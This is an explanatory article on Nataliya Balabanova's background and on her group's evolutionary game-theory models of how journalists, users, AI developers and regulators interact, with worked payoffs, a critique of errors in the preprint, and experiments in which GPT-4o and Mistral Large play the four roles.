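# Nataliya Balabanova's game-theoretic modelling of media, regulators and AI developers

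## Balabanova's research and the origins of the media model

Nataliya Balabanova is a mathematician at the University of Birmingham who works on dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time under fixed rules. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) describe a game between four groups: developers of AI products, users who decide whether to adopt them, regulators who may or may not check them, and commentators, meaning journalists and other opinion leaders who advise the users. Every group, including the commentators, looks after its own interests. The researchers ask when commentators can push developers towards safe products and regulators towards real enforcement. They use a mathematical model because good data on the effects of AI regulation do not exist yet, and the industry may have changed by the time such data arrive.

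Balabanova came to this subject from fluid mechanics. *Vortices on non-orientable manifolds* (Balabanova, 2020) was a seminar talk at the University of Manchester, which the announcement also lists as Balabanova's institution. A point vortex is an idealised whirlpool with all its spin at one point, and its strength is positive or negative depending on the direction of the spin. On a Möbius band, a strip joined into a loop with a half-twist, that sign has no fixed meaning, because a vortex that travels once round the loop comes back spinning the other way. In *A Hamiltonian approach for point vortices on non-orientable surfaces I*, Balabanova and Montaldi (2022) avoided this problem by following the vortices on a cylinder that covers the band twice, so that two vortices on the band become four on the cylinder. A companion paper by Balabanova and James Montaldi, a Manchester mathematician,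 treats the Klein bottle. The MaRDI portal's page *Nataliya A. Balabanova* also lists three papers from 2021 to 2024 on two bodies moving on a sphere.

In June 2023 Balabanova joined Manh Hong Duong's group at Birmingham as a postdoctoral researcher. Since July 2024 Duong and The Anh Han of Teesside University have mentored her jointly. Han's group had by then been modelling AI development for several years.

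In two papers that are not about AI, Balabanova, Duong and Christian Hilbe also studied how cooperation survives when the same two players meet repeatedly. The players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, let each player remember the last N rounds and followed a population as it shifts, in tiny steps, towards whatever strategy does best against the current one. This is difficult because strategies grow quickly with memory, needing 4 numbers for one remembered round, 16 for two and 64 for three. They proved that every path the population can take has a partner path that runs backwards in time, and that tit-for-tat (do what the other player did last) is always a resting point of one component of the dynamics. Balabanova,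 Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, studied players who take turns, as vampire bats do when they share blood, and conjectured that turn-taking matters less as memory grows.

### Evolutionary game theory

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary game theory in 1973 to explain animal behaviour, and researchers have since applied it to economics, climate policy and the governance of technology, according to the project description for Teesside University's *EPSRC standard grant "Evolutionary Game Theory Under Uncertainty"*. (EPSRC is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder.) The theory models a population in which each member follows a strategy, earns a payoff that depends on what others do, and sometimes copies someone who earns more. Members don't have to calculate anything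 or know the whole game, whereas classical game theory usually asks what a perfectly rational player would do.

With two strategies, one number describes the population: the share x that uses the first strategy. If the two strategies earn f₁ and f₂ on average, the replicator equation gives the speed at which that share changes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂)

Suppose that 20% of developers make safe products and earn 3.5, while the other 80% make unsafe ones and earn 3. The safe share then grows at 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 per unit of time. With the same difference in earnings, it grows at 0.125 when developers are evenly split, and at only about 0.005 when 99% are safe, because few unsafe developers are left to switch. At 0% it doesn't grow, even though safe products would earn more, because there is no safe developer to copy.

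So a uniform population always stays the same, whatever the payoffs. A more informative test is whether it is stable, meaning that it returns to the same state after a small disturbance. In the example, the all-unsafe population is unstable because a handful of safe developers would earn more and spread. Models of AI governance have one such equation for each group, and each group's payoffs depend on the shares of strategies in the other groups. For example, users' choices change what developers earn, and developers' choices change what regulators earn.

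The replicator equation assumes infinitely many players. In a finite population, chance also affects which strategies spread, and the Han group's papers model this through the copying rule. A player A compares itself with a randomly chosen player B from the same population and copies B's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where f_A and f_B are their payoffs and β measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. When β is zero, the probability is always 50%. At β = 0.1, a common setting in these papers, a payoff advantage of 0.5 for B raises it to only about 51%, so worse strategies often spread for a while by luck.

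Imitation alone would eventually leave everyone using the same strategy, with no way to change. The modellers therefore add rare mutations, in which a player tries a strategy at random. The population then moves from one uniform state to another, and the result is the proportion of time it spends in each. The simulations typically have 100 players per population, which is more than the number of leading AI developers, and there are even fewer regulators.

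### From the AI race to the question of trust

The Han group's work on AI began with a model of a race between developers. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), each developer needs a number of rounds to reach a large prize, market supremacy in some field. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the cost and moves at a higher speed s, but loses everything with probability p.

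When the prize is close and much larger than the income earned along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the probability of disaster. If all developers cut corners, they finish s times sooner and so earn s times as much per round, provided that no disaster occurs. As a group they do better being safe when (1 − p)s is less than 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. Imitation leads them to safety only under a stricter condition, p > 1 − 1/(3s), because a safe developer who meets an unsafe rival loses the prize. With s = 1.5 the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Regulation helps only when p is between them, in what the authors call the dilemma zone. Below 0.33 speed is worth the risk and regulation would make developers worse off, while above 0.78 they choose safety without it. If the prize is far away, a regulator should even encourage risk-taking under some conditions.

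That finding depends on defining welfare as the developers' combined payoff. The authors checked that it still holds when racing developers share the damage from a disaster, but the model has no separate population of users who could be hurt.

A regulator that wanted to intervene only in the dilemma zone would have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance, but nobody knows these early in the life of a technology. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues proposed a rule that works without this knowledge. Two developers may pledge to each other to act safely, and the pledge binds only if both sign. If one signs and then cuts corners, either the other developer slows it down, losing some speed itself, or an outside institution does. Developers who don't sign can take risks openly without being punished.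 In the model, this freedom produced more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, without suppressing beneficial risk-taking.

The outside institution in that model does its duty. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked what happens when regulators, too, want to make money. They modelled a "regulatory market", in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. A diligent regulator pays for tools and expert staff and makes a net profit of −1, while a lax one avoids the expense, detects nothing and makes 0. Without help from the government, regulators tend to become lax.

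The authors show why paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails. Companies in the model see how hard their regulator works before they decide how safe to be. If a diligent regulator deters them from unsafe behaviour, it collects no bounty, so diligence still makes a loss. The authors instead recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay every regulator except one found to have missed unsafe behaviour that it should have detected. A regulator can then earn money by deterring unsafe behaviour, but the government needs considerable technical capacity of its own to discover what a regulator missed. The *Journal of Physics: Complexity* published the paper in 2024, with "auditors" in the title where the preprint had "Regulatory Markets".

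Users finally entered with Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, the direct ancestor of the media paper. It has three populations. Write x for the share of users who trust and adopt AI, y for the share of developers who make safe products, and z for the share of regulators who enforce the rules. A safe developer's advantage over an unsafe one is

−c + u·x·z

where c is the extra cost of safety and u the punishment for being caught. With the authors' values, c = 0.5 and u = 1.5, safety pays only if x times z exceeds one third. Developers need both customers to lose and a regulator who might act.

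But in the basic model the regulators do not act. Enforcing costs them money, punishing costs more, and they receive the same funding either way, so an idle regulator always earns more than an active one. Harsher punishment does not help, because no regulator imposes it. Developers then drop safety. Users still adopt unsafe AI if it brings them some benefit, but if it harms them they stay away and no market forms.

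Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, and it ran into much the same trouble as the bounties. Once most developers are safe, there is little to catch, regulators relax, unsafe products return, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. For some starting points the populations go round this loop for ever. (The paper also lists a state with full trust, safe products and idle regulators as stable when unsafe AI harms users. By its own formula that is a mistake, since without enforcement a developer in that state gains c by turning unsafe.)

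The other remedy was to let users see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only under a regulator who enforces. Regulators' funding comes from adoption, so those who don't enforce lose their income. When all developers are safe, the advantage of enforcing is b·x − k, where b is the funding that comes with adoption, x is the share of users who trust, and k is the cost of regulating. With b = 4 and k = 0.5, enforcement pays once more than one user in eight trusts, and in the simulations trust, enforcement and safe development could all become common together. If k is 5 instead, enforcement does not pay even when every user trusts. Users who check reputations can then lower adoption, because they reject products that would have benefited them somewhat.

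The remedy assumes that users already know which regulators do their job. In the model, this knowledge is public and free. Real users mostly don't know how thoroughly a given AI system has been audited, and Alalawi and colleagues recognised this gap. They suggested in their discussion that academics and commentators could tell users how effective regulation is, and that a later model might include this group as another population.

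Another option was for users to check on developers themselves. *Trust or Check?* (2026) takes this approach, treating trust in an AI system as monitoring it less often. In its model, users who trust completely allow companies to shift more and more risk onto them. Balabanova and colleagues instead took up the suggestion about commentators. Unlike the 2024 model, which used public reputations, theirs includes the financial cost of investigating and the possibility that a commentator may prefer to guess.

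### How the media paper came about

The paper grew out of a workshop called "AI Governance Modelling", which Han ran with money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. It has 18 authors from ten institutions. Nine of them also co-wrote *Trust AI Regulation?*, which had eleven authors, but Balabanova did not. The names are in alphabetical order except for one pair, and Han is the corresponding author, as in 2024, when Zainab Alalawi came first alphabetically. Balabanova's being listed first therefore doesn't indicate who led the work. Balabanova does not appear to have discussed AI in any interview or solo publication, so the paper's conclusions belong to the group.

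Balabanova's and Duong's part of the funding came from EPSRC, which jointly supports Birmingham and Teesside's research on games with uncertain payoffs. The Birmingham project runs until June 2027, according to the University of Birmingham's *Evolutionary Game Theory Under Uncertainty* page.

The preprint by Balabanova and colleagues is dated 12 March 2025. *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* accepted the paper on 29 April 2026 and put it online the next day.

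## The game between users, commentators, developers and regulators

Balabanova and colleagues added commentators to the model of *Trust AI Regulation?*, which Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2026) have since published in *Applied Mathematics and Computation*. Each round of the game brings together one member of each group, and each member has two choices:

- A commentator either investigates, which costs money but always leads to a correct recommendation, or guesses.
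- A user either follows the recommendation (conditional trust) or never adopts AI.
- A developer makes either a safe product or an unsafe one.
- A regulator either enforces the rules or stays idle.

No user in this model adopts AI regardless of advice or examines a product personally, so developers can reach customers only through commentators.

### Choices and payoffs

Thirteen parameters determine each player's payoff. The last column gives the values for this section's worked example. The authors used the same values to solve the replicator equations numerically.

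| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b_U | User's benefit from adopting a safe product | 4 |
| ε | Share of that benefit left if the product is unsafe | 0.2 or −0.1 |
| b_P | Developer's income when a user adopts its product | 4 |
| c_P | Extra cost of making the product safe | 0.5 |
| u | Punishment for an unsafe developer | 1.5 |
| b_R | Regulator's income when a user adopts a product | 4 |
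| c_R | Cost of enforcing the rules | 0.5 or 5 |
| b_fo | Regulator's reward for catching an unsafe developer | 1 |
| v | Regulator's cost of punishing that developer | 0.5 |
| b_I | Commentator's gain in reputation from a correct recommendation | varies |
| c_w | Commentator's loss of reputation from an incorrect one | 1 |
| c_I | Commentator's cost of investigating | 0.5 or 5 |
| p_w | Probability that a guess is wrong | 0.5 |

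Regulators earn b_R because taxes on AI sales pay for regulation, or because governments spend more on it as more people use AI.

The authors print the payoffs for each version of the game in a table of 16 rows, one for every combination of choices. For users, developers and regulators, these come down to four outcomes:

| Outcome | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| User adopts a safe product | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
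| User adopts an unsafe product, regulator enforces | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R + b_fo − v |
| User adopts an unsafe product, regulator is idle | εb_U | b_P | b_R |
| User does not adopt | 0 | −c_P if safe, 0 if unsafe | 0 |

Enforcement also lowers the regulator's payoff by c_R in every row. The regulator punishes the developer of an unsafe product only if someone has adopted it, so an unsafe product that nobody uses does not lower its developer's payoff.

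If the user listens to a commentator, a correct recommendation adds b_I to the commentator's payoff and an incorrect one subtracts c_w. If the user doesn't listen, the commentator's reputation doesn't change, but a commentator who investigated still loses c_I.

### What the commentators reveal

In Model I, commentators investigate developers. An investigator finds out whether the product is safe and recommends it only if it is. In Model II, commentators investigate regulators. An investigator finds out whether the regulator enforces the rules and, if so, recommends the product without knowing whether it is safe. In both models, a guesser gives the opposite of the correct advice with probability p_w.

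The probability that a user with conditional trust adopts the product is therefore:

| Developer and regulator | Model I, investigator | Model I, guesser | Model II, investigator | Model II, guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, enforcing | 1 | 1 − p_w | 1 | 1 − p_w |
| Safe, idle | 1 | 1 − p_w | 0 | p_w |
| Unsafe, enforcing | 0 | p_w | 1 | 1 − p_w |
| Unsafe, idle | 0 | p_w | 0 | p_w |

The models differ most when the developer is safe and the regulator is idle. If the commentator is honest, the developer's product sells in Model I but not in Model II. An unsafe developer facing an enforcing regulator loses its customers in Model I, but in Model II it keeps them and incurs the punishment u. Developers' incentive to be safe is therefore commercial in Model I and legal in Model II.

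### When investigation pays

Let x be the share of commentators who investigate, y the share of users who follow their advice, z the share of developers who make safe products and w the share of regulators who enforce. An investigator earns y·b_I − c_I on average. A guesser earns y[(1 − p_w)b_I − p_w·c_w]. Investigating is better when

y·p_w·(b_I + c_w) > c_I

An investigator avoids a mistake that a guesser would make with probability p_w. For each mistake, the guesser loses the reputation b_I that correct advice would have earned and also incurs the penalty c_w. The whole benefit of investigating is multiplied by y because it depends on users listening.

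If all users follow the advice, the condition with the example's numbers becomes 0.5 × (b_I + 1) > c_I. If an investigation costs 0.5, any positive b_I is enough. If it costs 5, b_I must exceed 9, which is more than twice what a user gains from a safe product.

The condition is the same in both models and does not depend on z or w. Commentators therefore have as much reason to investigate when every developer is safe as when none is. This avoids the weakness of bounties for catching unsafe developers, but only because the model assumes that p_w is fixed. If every product were safe, a commentator who always recommended adoption would always be right without investigating, yet the model assumes such a commentator is wrong half the time. If commentators who guess could learn from experience, the reward for investigating would shrink as products became safer, and unsafe products could return.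 The condition also assumes that the public eventually finds out which recommendations were wrong.

### Incentives when commentators investigate developers

If all commentators investigate in Model I, a safe developer earns y·b_P − c_P and an unsafe one earns nothing. Safety pays when

y·b_P > c_P

With the example's numbers, more than one user in eight must follow the commentators. Neither the punishment u nor the share of enforcing regulators w affects the developer's choice. Since nobody adopts an unsafe product, regulators have nothing to catch, and their income doesn't depend on their effort. Enforcing leaves them worse off by c_R, so they stop.

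This result depends heavily on strong assumptions. Investigators never make errors, and an unsafe developer loses all its customers for the round after one correct warning. Warnings would hurt a developer less if it could still sell to people who ignore commentators.

When some commentators guess, a safe developer's advantage over an unsafe one is

y·b_P − c_P − (1 − x)·y·p_w·(2b_P − u·w)

Guessers hurt safe developers by wrongly warning users away from their products and help unsafe developers by wrongly recommending theirs, so b_P appears twice in the last bracket. The possible punishment, u·w, makes a wrongly recommended unsafe product less profitable.

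Suppose investigation costs too much and every commentator guesses. Safe and unsafe developers then each sell half the time. A safe developer earns 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5, while an unsafe one earns 2 if regulators are idle or 1.25 if they enforce. Being safe would earn more if more than two thirds of regulators enforced. But even when every developer is unsafe, a regulator who enforces expects only 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 from catching them, and enforcing costs at least 0.5. Regulators therefore stay idle and developers abandon safety. Users' payoff falls from 4 with honest commentators to 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.4, and they keep following the advice because 0.4 is still better than nothing.

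A small share of investigators is enough to prevent this. When regulators are idle and users are attentive, developers do better by being safe as long as more than one commentator in eight investigates. However, that share rarely stays in the middle, because all commentators face the same incentive. They all end up investigating or all stop, depending on whether it benefits them.

The collapse also depends on guesses being no better than a coin toss. If p_w were below about 0.44, safe products would earn more than unsafe ones even if every commentator guessed and every regulator did nothing. Commentators who guessed right 57% of the time could therefore keep this market safe, because developers of safe products would sell slightly more often and the extra income would cover the small cost of safety.

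### Incentives when commentators investigate regulators

With honest commentators in Model II, safe and unsafe products sell equally often, since the recommendation depends only on the regulator. A developer gains from safety only by avoiding punishment, and safety pays when

y·w·u > c_P

In the example, y times w must exceed one third, as in the 2024 model.

Honest commentators serve the same function as the public reputations in *Trust AI Regulation?*, so idle regulators again lose their income. When all users follow the advice and all developers are safe, regulators earn more by enforcing than by staying idle if b_R > c_R. At c_R = 0.5, an enforcing regulator earns 3.5 and an idle one earns nothing.

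At c_R = 5, a regulator that enforces the rules would lose 1. Catching and punishing unsafe developers would bring in only another 0.5, which would not cover the loss. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, commentators correctly advise against adoption, and developers, left without customers, stop building safe systems. Commentators still do well, because a correct warning earns them as much reputation as a correct recommendation. In Model I the same cost of enforcement does no harm, because the regulator isn't needed there.

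Balabanova and colleagues' numerical solutions fit these thresholds. The two models behaved similarly except when the cost of investigating was low (c_I = 0.5) and the cost of enforcing was high (c_R = 5), whether b_I was 1 or 5.

If commentators guess in Model II, they recommend products under enforcing and idle regulators equally often. When developers make safe products, an enforcing regulator then earns 1.5 and an idle one earns 2. So regulators stop enforcing, and developers stop making safe products soon after. Expensive investigation therefore undermines safe development in both models.

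With these numbers, Model I works under more conditions, but the comparison uses the same c_I for both models. Testing whether an AI product is safe may cost far more or far less than checking whether a public agency does its job.

### Harmful products and stable states

The parameter ε determines whether users have any reason to be cautious. When ε is positive, an unsafe product is worse for the user than a safe one but better than none. Following commentators' advice then always earns a user at least as much as staying away, even if every product is unsafe and every commentator guesses. Balabanova and colleagues call such users naive. Since ε measures only the user's own benefit, it would still be positive for a product that helps its user a little but endangers other people.

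When ε is negative, users can lose by listening. At ε = −0.1, a user who follows a guesser in a market of unsafe products expects a payoff of 0.5 × (−0.1) × 4 = −0.2. A population in which nobody adopts AI is then stable. Without listeners, commentators get no reputation for investigating, developers get no customers for being safe, and regulators get no income for enforcing, so anyone who acts responsibly alone lowers their own payoff.

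To find all such states, the authors calculated four eigenvalues for each of the 16 uniform states, in which everyone in a group does the same thing. Each eigenvalue is the rate at which a few members of one group who switch strategy would grow in number. If all four are negative, every deviation dies out and the state is stable. The states that matter most for the worked example are:

| Commentators, users, developers, regulators | Stable in Model I if | Stable in Model II if |
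|---|---|---|
| Investigate, trust, safe, idle | p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I and b_P > c_P | never |
| Investigate, trust, safe, enforce | never | p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I, u > c_P and b_R > c_R |
| Guess, no trust, unsafe, idle | ε < 0 | ε < 0 |

When unsafe products are harmful, the safe state and the state without adoption can both be stable, and which one the market reaches depends on where it starts. For example, at c_I = 0.5 and b_I = 1, commentators gain from investigating only while more than half of users are listening. If fewer listen at the start, the market may never produce the honest commentators needed to make it trustworthy.

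States in which all four groups remain mixed are rare. The authors proved that Model I has none when ε is between 0 and 1, because users then always gain by trusting. It also has none when the regulator loses more by punishing an unsafe developer than it gains by catching one, because enforcement then never benefits the regulator. For Model II, they drew 10,000 random sets of parameters and seldom found a mixed state.

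### Simulations with finite populations

The authors also simulated finite populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, with β = 0.1. A strategy spreads through a whole population by many copying decisions, so a difference in payoff affects its chance of taking over far more than it affects any single decision. By the authors' formula, a strategy that starts with one member in a population of 100 has a 4.9% chance of taking over if it earns 0.5 more than the strategy everyone else uses, a 1% chance if it earns the same, and about a 0.03% chance if it earns 0.5 less. Over long periods, the populations' behaviour therefore still mostly matches the thresholds.

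The first set of simulations assumed that commentators were honest. When commentators investigated developers, the populations settled mainly into a state where users trusted, developers made safe products and regulators rarely enforced. The copying formula implies that regulators who lose 0.5 by enforcing would enforce less than 1% of the time. Trust could become established easily because users who listen to an honest investigator never adopt an unsafe product and so risk nothing.

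When the honest commentators investigated regulators instead, trust, safety and enforcement were common together over a wide range of parameters. The authors name one exception, which occurs when enforcement is very costly (c_R = 5) and unsafe AI still benefits users. Judging by the payoffs, the cost alone seems enough to keep enforcement from lasting, because an enforcing regulator loses 1 at full trust and safety whatever the value of ε.

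The second set let commentators choose. Balabanova and colleagues present results for an investigation cost of 5, which they consider less realistic than 0.5 but a harder test. At that cost, the sum of b_I and c_w must exceed 10 before investigating is worthwhile. When both were low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. When they were high enough, commentators investigated and developers had to take safety seriously. Regulators mostly stayed idle in Model I, while in Model II the commentators strengthened the need for enforcement. The authors report very similar findings at a cost of 0.5, where the sum need only exceed 1.

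All the simulations with self-interested commentators used ε = 0.2, so the simulated users had no reason to stop listening when reporting collapsed. For harmful AI, Balabanova and her co-authors solved the replicator equations at ε = −0.1, which represents a mild harm of 0.4 compared with a possible benefit of 4.

### Errors in the preprint

The preprint contains several slips, including an inconsistent definition of p_w. The parameter list and payoff tables treat it as the probability that a guess is wrong, but a paragraph between them defines it as the probability that a guess is right. This doesn't affect the simulations, which set p_w to 0.5, where both definitions give the same numbers.

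A more confusing mistake concerns the main result of Model I. According to the table of eigenvalues, "investigate, trust, safe, idle" is stable under the conditions given above, but the written list of stable states has "investigate, trust, unsafe, enforce" in its place. The second state can't be stable, because the regulator would save c_R by going idle. The conditions printed beside it are those for the missing state. The authors code the two states as 1110 and 1101, so they probably swapped the last two digits.

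The lists also omit the states in which commentators guess well enough to keep developers safe. In both models, the printed equation for regulators begins with the developers' factor, z(1 − z), but should begin with w(1 − w) according to the general formula. This error affects neither the eigenvalues, which follow the general formula, nor the thresholds, which come directly from the payoffs. The abstract of the journal article by Balabanova and colleagues is identical to the preprint's, so the main conclusions are unchanged.

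## Language models playing the same game

In the evolutionary model, players only copy whoever earns more. Balabanova and colleagues also had large language models play the four roles, to compare their choices with the theory's predictions. They did this because other researchers had suggested that such models could imitate human decisions and serve as players in experiments. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, both widely used when the preprint appeared in March 2025.

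### From payoff table to prompt

The experiments ran on FAIRGAME, open-source software that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues built to have language models play any game with a payoff table (*FAIRGAME*, 2025). A researcher supplies one file that lists the players, their choices, the payoffs and the number of rounds, and another that describes the game, with gaps to be filled in. In each round, FAIRGAME fills in the gaps for each player, sends the text to the model, reads the choice from its reply and works out the payoff. The next round's prompt includes the history so far.

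Buscemi and colleagues first tested the software with four models, five languages and two classic games, collecting 72,000 decisions. The choices varied with the model and the language. The models also recognised the prisoner's dilemma when the researchers disguised it as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together. Their choices may therefore have reflected material about the game in their training data. This is less of a problem for the media game, which was new.

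In the media game, four agents running on the same model each made one choice, without communicating and without an assigned personality. The prompt described the roles in a paragraph, listed the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices, and told the agent to maximise its rewards and reply with only its choice. Every player's choices were labelled "Option A" and "Option B", in case models reacted differently to a word such as "trust".

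The preprint prints one complete prompt, written for a regulator in Model I, where commentators investigate developers. Four of its outcomes show how it works:

| Outcome | Choices | Regulator | Developer | User | Commentator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enforce, safe, adopt, investigate | −1 | 3.5 | 4 | −5 |
| 2 | Idle, safe, adopt, investigate | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | −5 |
| 11 | Enforce, unsafe, adopt, guess | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
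| 12 | Idle, unsafe, adopt, guess | 2 | 2 | −0.2 | 0 |

In outcome 1, the regulator earns 4 because the user adopts the product, but loses 5 by enforcing. If only the regulator switches to Option B, the result is outcome 2 and it keeps the full 4. The commentator loses 5 in both cases because this version of the game offers no reputation for correct advice. In outcomes 11 and 12, a commentator who guesses recommends the unsafe product half the time, so the user loses 0.2 on average.

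The prompt does not specify which choice each option represents. Its opening paragraph mentions trusting developers or verifying their products, fast or cautious development, and rejecting or adopting AI. Option A is the second choice in each pair. Only the commentator's choices are listed in the same order as the options. An agent that relied on word order would therefore get its options backwards in three of the four roles, unless it worked out their meaning from the payoffs.

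The paragraph also describes users as simply adopting or rejecting AI, although the payoffs assume that a user who "adopts" follows the commentator's advice.

### What the models chose

The authors' description of the results comes down to this:

| Role | Model I (developers investigated) | Model II (regulators investigated) |
|---|---|---|
| Commentators | Investigate when the reputational reward is high enough | The same |
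| Users | Nearly always adopt | Nearly always adopt, GPT-4o slightly less often at high rewards |
| Developers | Mostly safe | Safe less often |
| Regulators | Never enforce | Seldom enforce, Mistral Large slightly more often |

GPT-4o's commentators investigated more than Mistral Large's in both game-theoretic models. When correct advice earned no reputation, a larger penalty for wrong advice made commentators investigate more. This fits the theory, in which the reward and the penalty count equally.

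The preprint is inconsistent about the payoffs, which affect how much the other results show. The printed prompt implies an enforcement cost of c_R = 5 and harmful unsafe products, with ε = −0.1. It also seems to use a reward of 5 for catching an unsafe developer, whereas the theoretical analysis used 1. A reward of 5 would explain the regulator's payoff in outcome 11: 0.5 × (4 + 5 − 0.5) − 5 = −0.75, which rounds to −0.8. But the discussion gives ε = 0.2, and the results captions refer back to simulations with c_R = 0.5 and a reward of 1, so the printed prompt probably comes from a different set of runs.

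In Model I, staying idle gives regulators a higher payoff with the printed prompt's values, whatever the other three players do, and never a lower one with the simulations' values. A language model that reads the table correctly will choose it without reasoning about the other players. The same is true of adopting for users if ε is 0.2, since it then never gives them a lower payoff than refusing. Agreement with theory in these two roles is therefore weak evidence of strategic reasoning.

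If ε was really −0.1, users should sometimes have refused to use the product. In the game as printed, commentators always do better by guessing, and regulators always do better by staying idle. A developer who expects this should make an unsafe product, and a user who expects all three choices should not use it.

Developers face a harder choice in Model I, because making a safe product benefits them only if users adopt it and enough commentators investigate. They mostly made safe products, which matches the theory in settings where commentators have a reason to investigate. The paper attributes this safety to commentators' investigations, but that can't explain safe products in settings where commentators guessed.

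The authors say that the regulators' idleness in Model II contradicts the theory. This depends on c_R, as can be seen from what a regulator gains by enforcing when the user adopts and the reward for catching an unsafe developer is 1:

| Commentator and developer | Gain at c_R = 0.5 | Gain at c_R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates, safe | 3.5 | −1 |
| Investigates, unsafe | 4 | −0.5 |
| Guesses, safe | −0.5 | −5 |
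| Guesses, unsafe | −0.25 | −4.75 |

If enforcing costs 5, the regulator always does better by staying idle, and there is no contradiction. But if the reward was 5, as in the printed prompt, enforcing would be better in the second row even at this cost. If the cost is 0.5, as the captions suggest, the paper's claim is correct for settings in which commentators investigate. A regulator facing a safe developer and a user who adopts should then enforce if the chance that the commentator investigates is more than one in eight.

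The prompt may explain why the regulators did not. The paper gives one template, which it says was used for all experiments, and this template tells every agent that commentators investigate the developer. If that sentence wasn't changed for Model II, agents could tell only from the payoffs that the regulator was the one under scrutiny. The payoffs are enough to explain the developers' behaviour, since making a safe product when regulators are idle only lowers their payoff by 0.5 in this version of the game.

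Even a perfect match with the theory would not show that language models behave like an evolving population. The theory describes where a population ends up after many rounds of copying, but here each agent answered once, with no history and no chance to copy others. Repeating the prompt also differs from asking many people, because every answer comes from the same model and the variation between answers depends partly on a randomness setting. In the original FAIRGAME tests, that setting was 1.0 for the GPT model and 0.3 for Mistral Large.

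### The same models without commentators

A month after the media preprint, the same 18 authors released a companion study, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), with users, developers and regulators as the three roles. The study again used GPT-4o and Mistral Large, with payoffs from the 2024 model by Alalawi and co-authors. The researchers ran the game with and without visible reputations for regulators.

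When reputations are visible, the theory predicts cooperation (trust, safe products and enforcement) if the cost of enforcement is low (c_R = 0.5), and no trust, unsafe products and no enforcement if it is high (c_R = 5). In single-round games, GPT-4o's agents mostly cooperated at both costs, though less often at the higher one. Mistral Large's agents mostly chose not to cooperate at both costs. Each model's behaviour therefore mostly matched the theory at only one of the two costs.

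Without visible reputations, Mistral Large favoured the outcome in which users trust, developers build safely and regulators enforce, even when enforcing cost 5. A regulator in that outcome earns −1 but could earn 4 by staying idle. Mistral's regulators therefore often enforced against their own interest, although they had never enforced in Model I of the media game. GPT-4o's users mostly refused to adopt the developers' products, and its regulators enforced more often as the reward for catching unsafe developers grew. The theory had mostly predicted trusting users, unsafe products and idle regulators.

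Buscemi and colleagues also had the same three agents play ten rounds. When GPT-4o played the roles, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation dipped at first and then recovered.

The authors also tested the version with visible reputations, cheap enforcement and harmful unsafe products by giving one agent at a time a one-line personality, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator. GPT-4o had favoured trust in this setting without personalities, but with most of them, the most common outcome for both models was no trust, unsafe products and idle regulators.

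Balabanova and her colleagues hypothesise that the models absorbed real public distrust of AI companies and regulators from their training data. They also warn that the choice of model strongly affects the results, as the choice of participants does in an experiment with people. Their more practical reason for such tests is that organisations may use AI agents to help draft rules for AI, in which case the agents' tendencies matter whether or not they resemble people's.

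### Can language models stand in for people?

Later experiments give several reasons for caution. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, used a design very close to the media game's. An industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen each choose once between two options, giving 16 possible outcomes. They tested four small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these scenarios, the payoffs favoured pollution and inaction, meaning that no player could gain by changing only their own choice from that outcome.

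When the prompt described each role's motives, the models almost never reached that outcome, even though they could see every payoff. When the prompt showed the payoffs without those descriptions, two Qwen models reached it 65–90% of the time, but the Llama and Mistral models still did not. The media experiment resembles this last condition because its agents had role names and payoffs but no personalities. Removing the personalities doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the payoffs.

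Some models may not understand the game well enough for their choices to mean much. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam, Han and colleagues studied seven models in a race between AI companies that choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Before interpreting any choices, they asked the models 41 questions about the rules, the current state of the race and the payoffs. Some models recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Changing how the models had to express their choices could also change their later choices, even though the game stayed the same.

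Pham and colleagues then compared the models with people who had played the two-player race. The models tended to use more extreme and less varied strategies, and two models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices could react quite differently to a rival. The researchers use the human data as a reference and don't regard the models as replacements for human participants. Balabanova and co-authors report neither a comprehension test nor human data for the media game, so it's hard to tell whether an unexpected choice is due to regulation, the model or the prompt.

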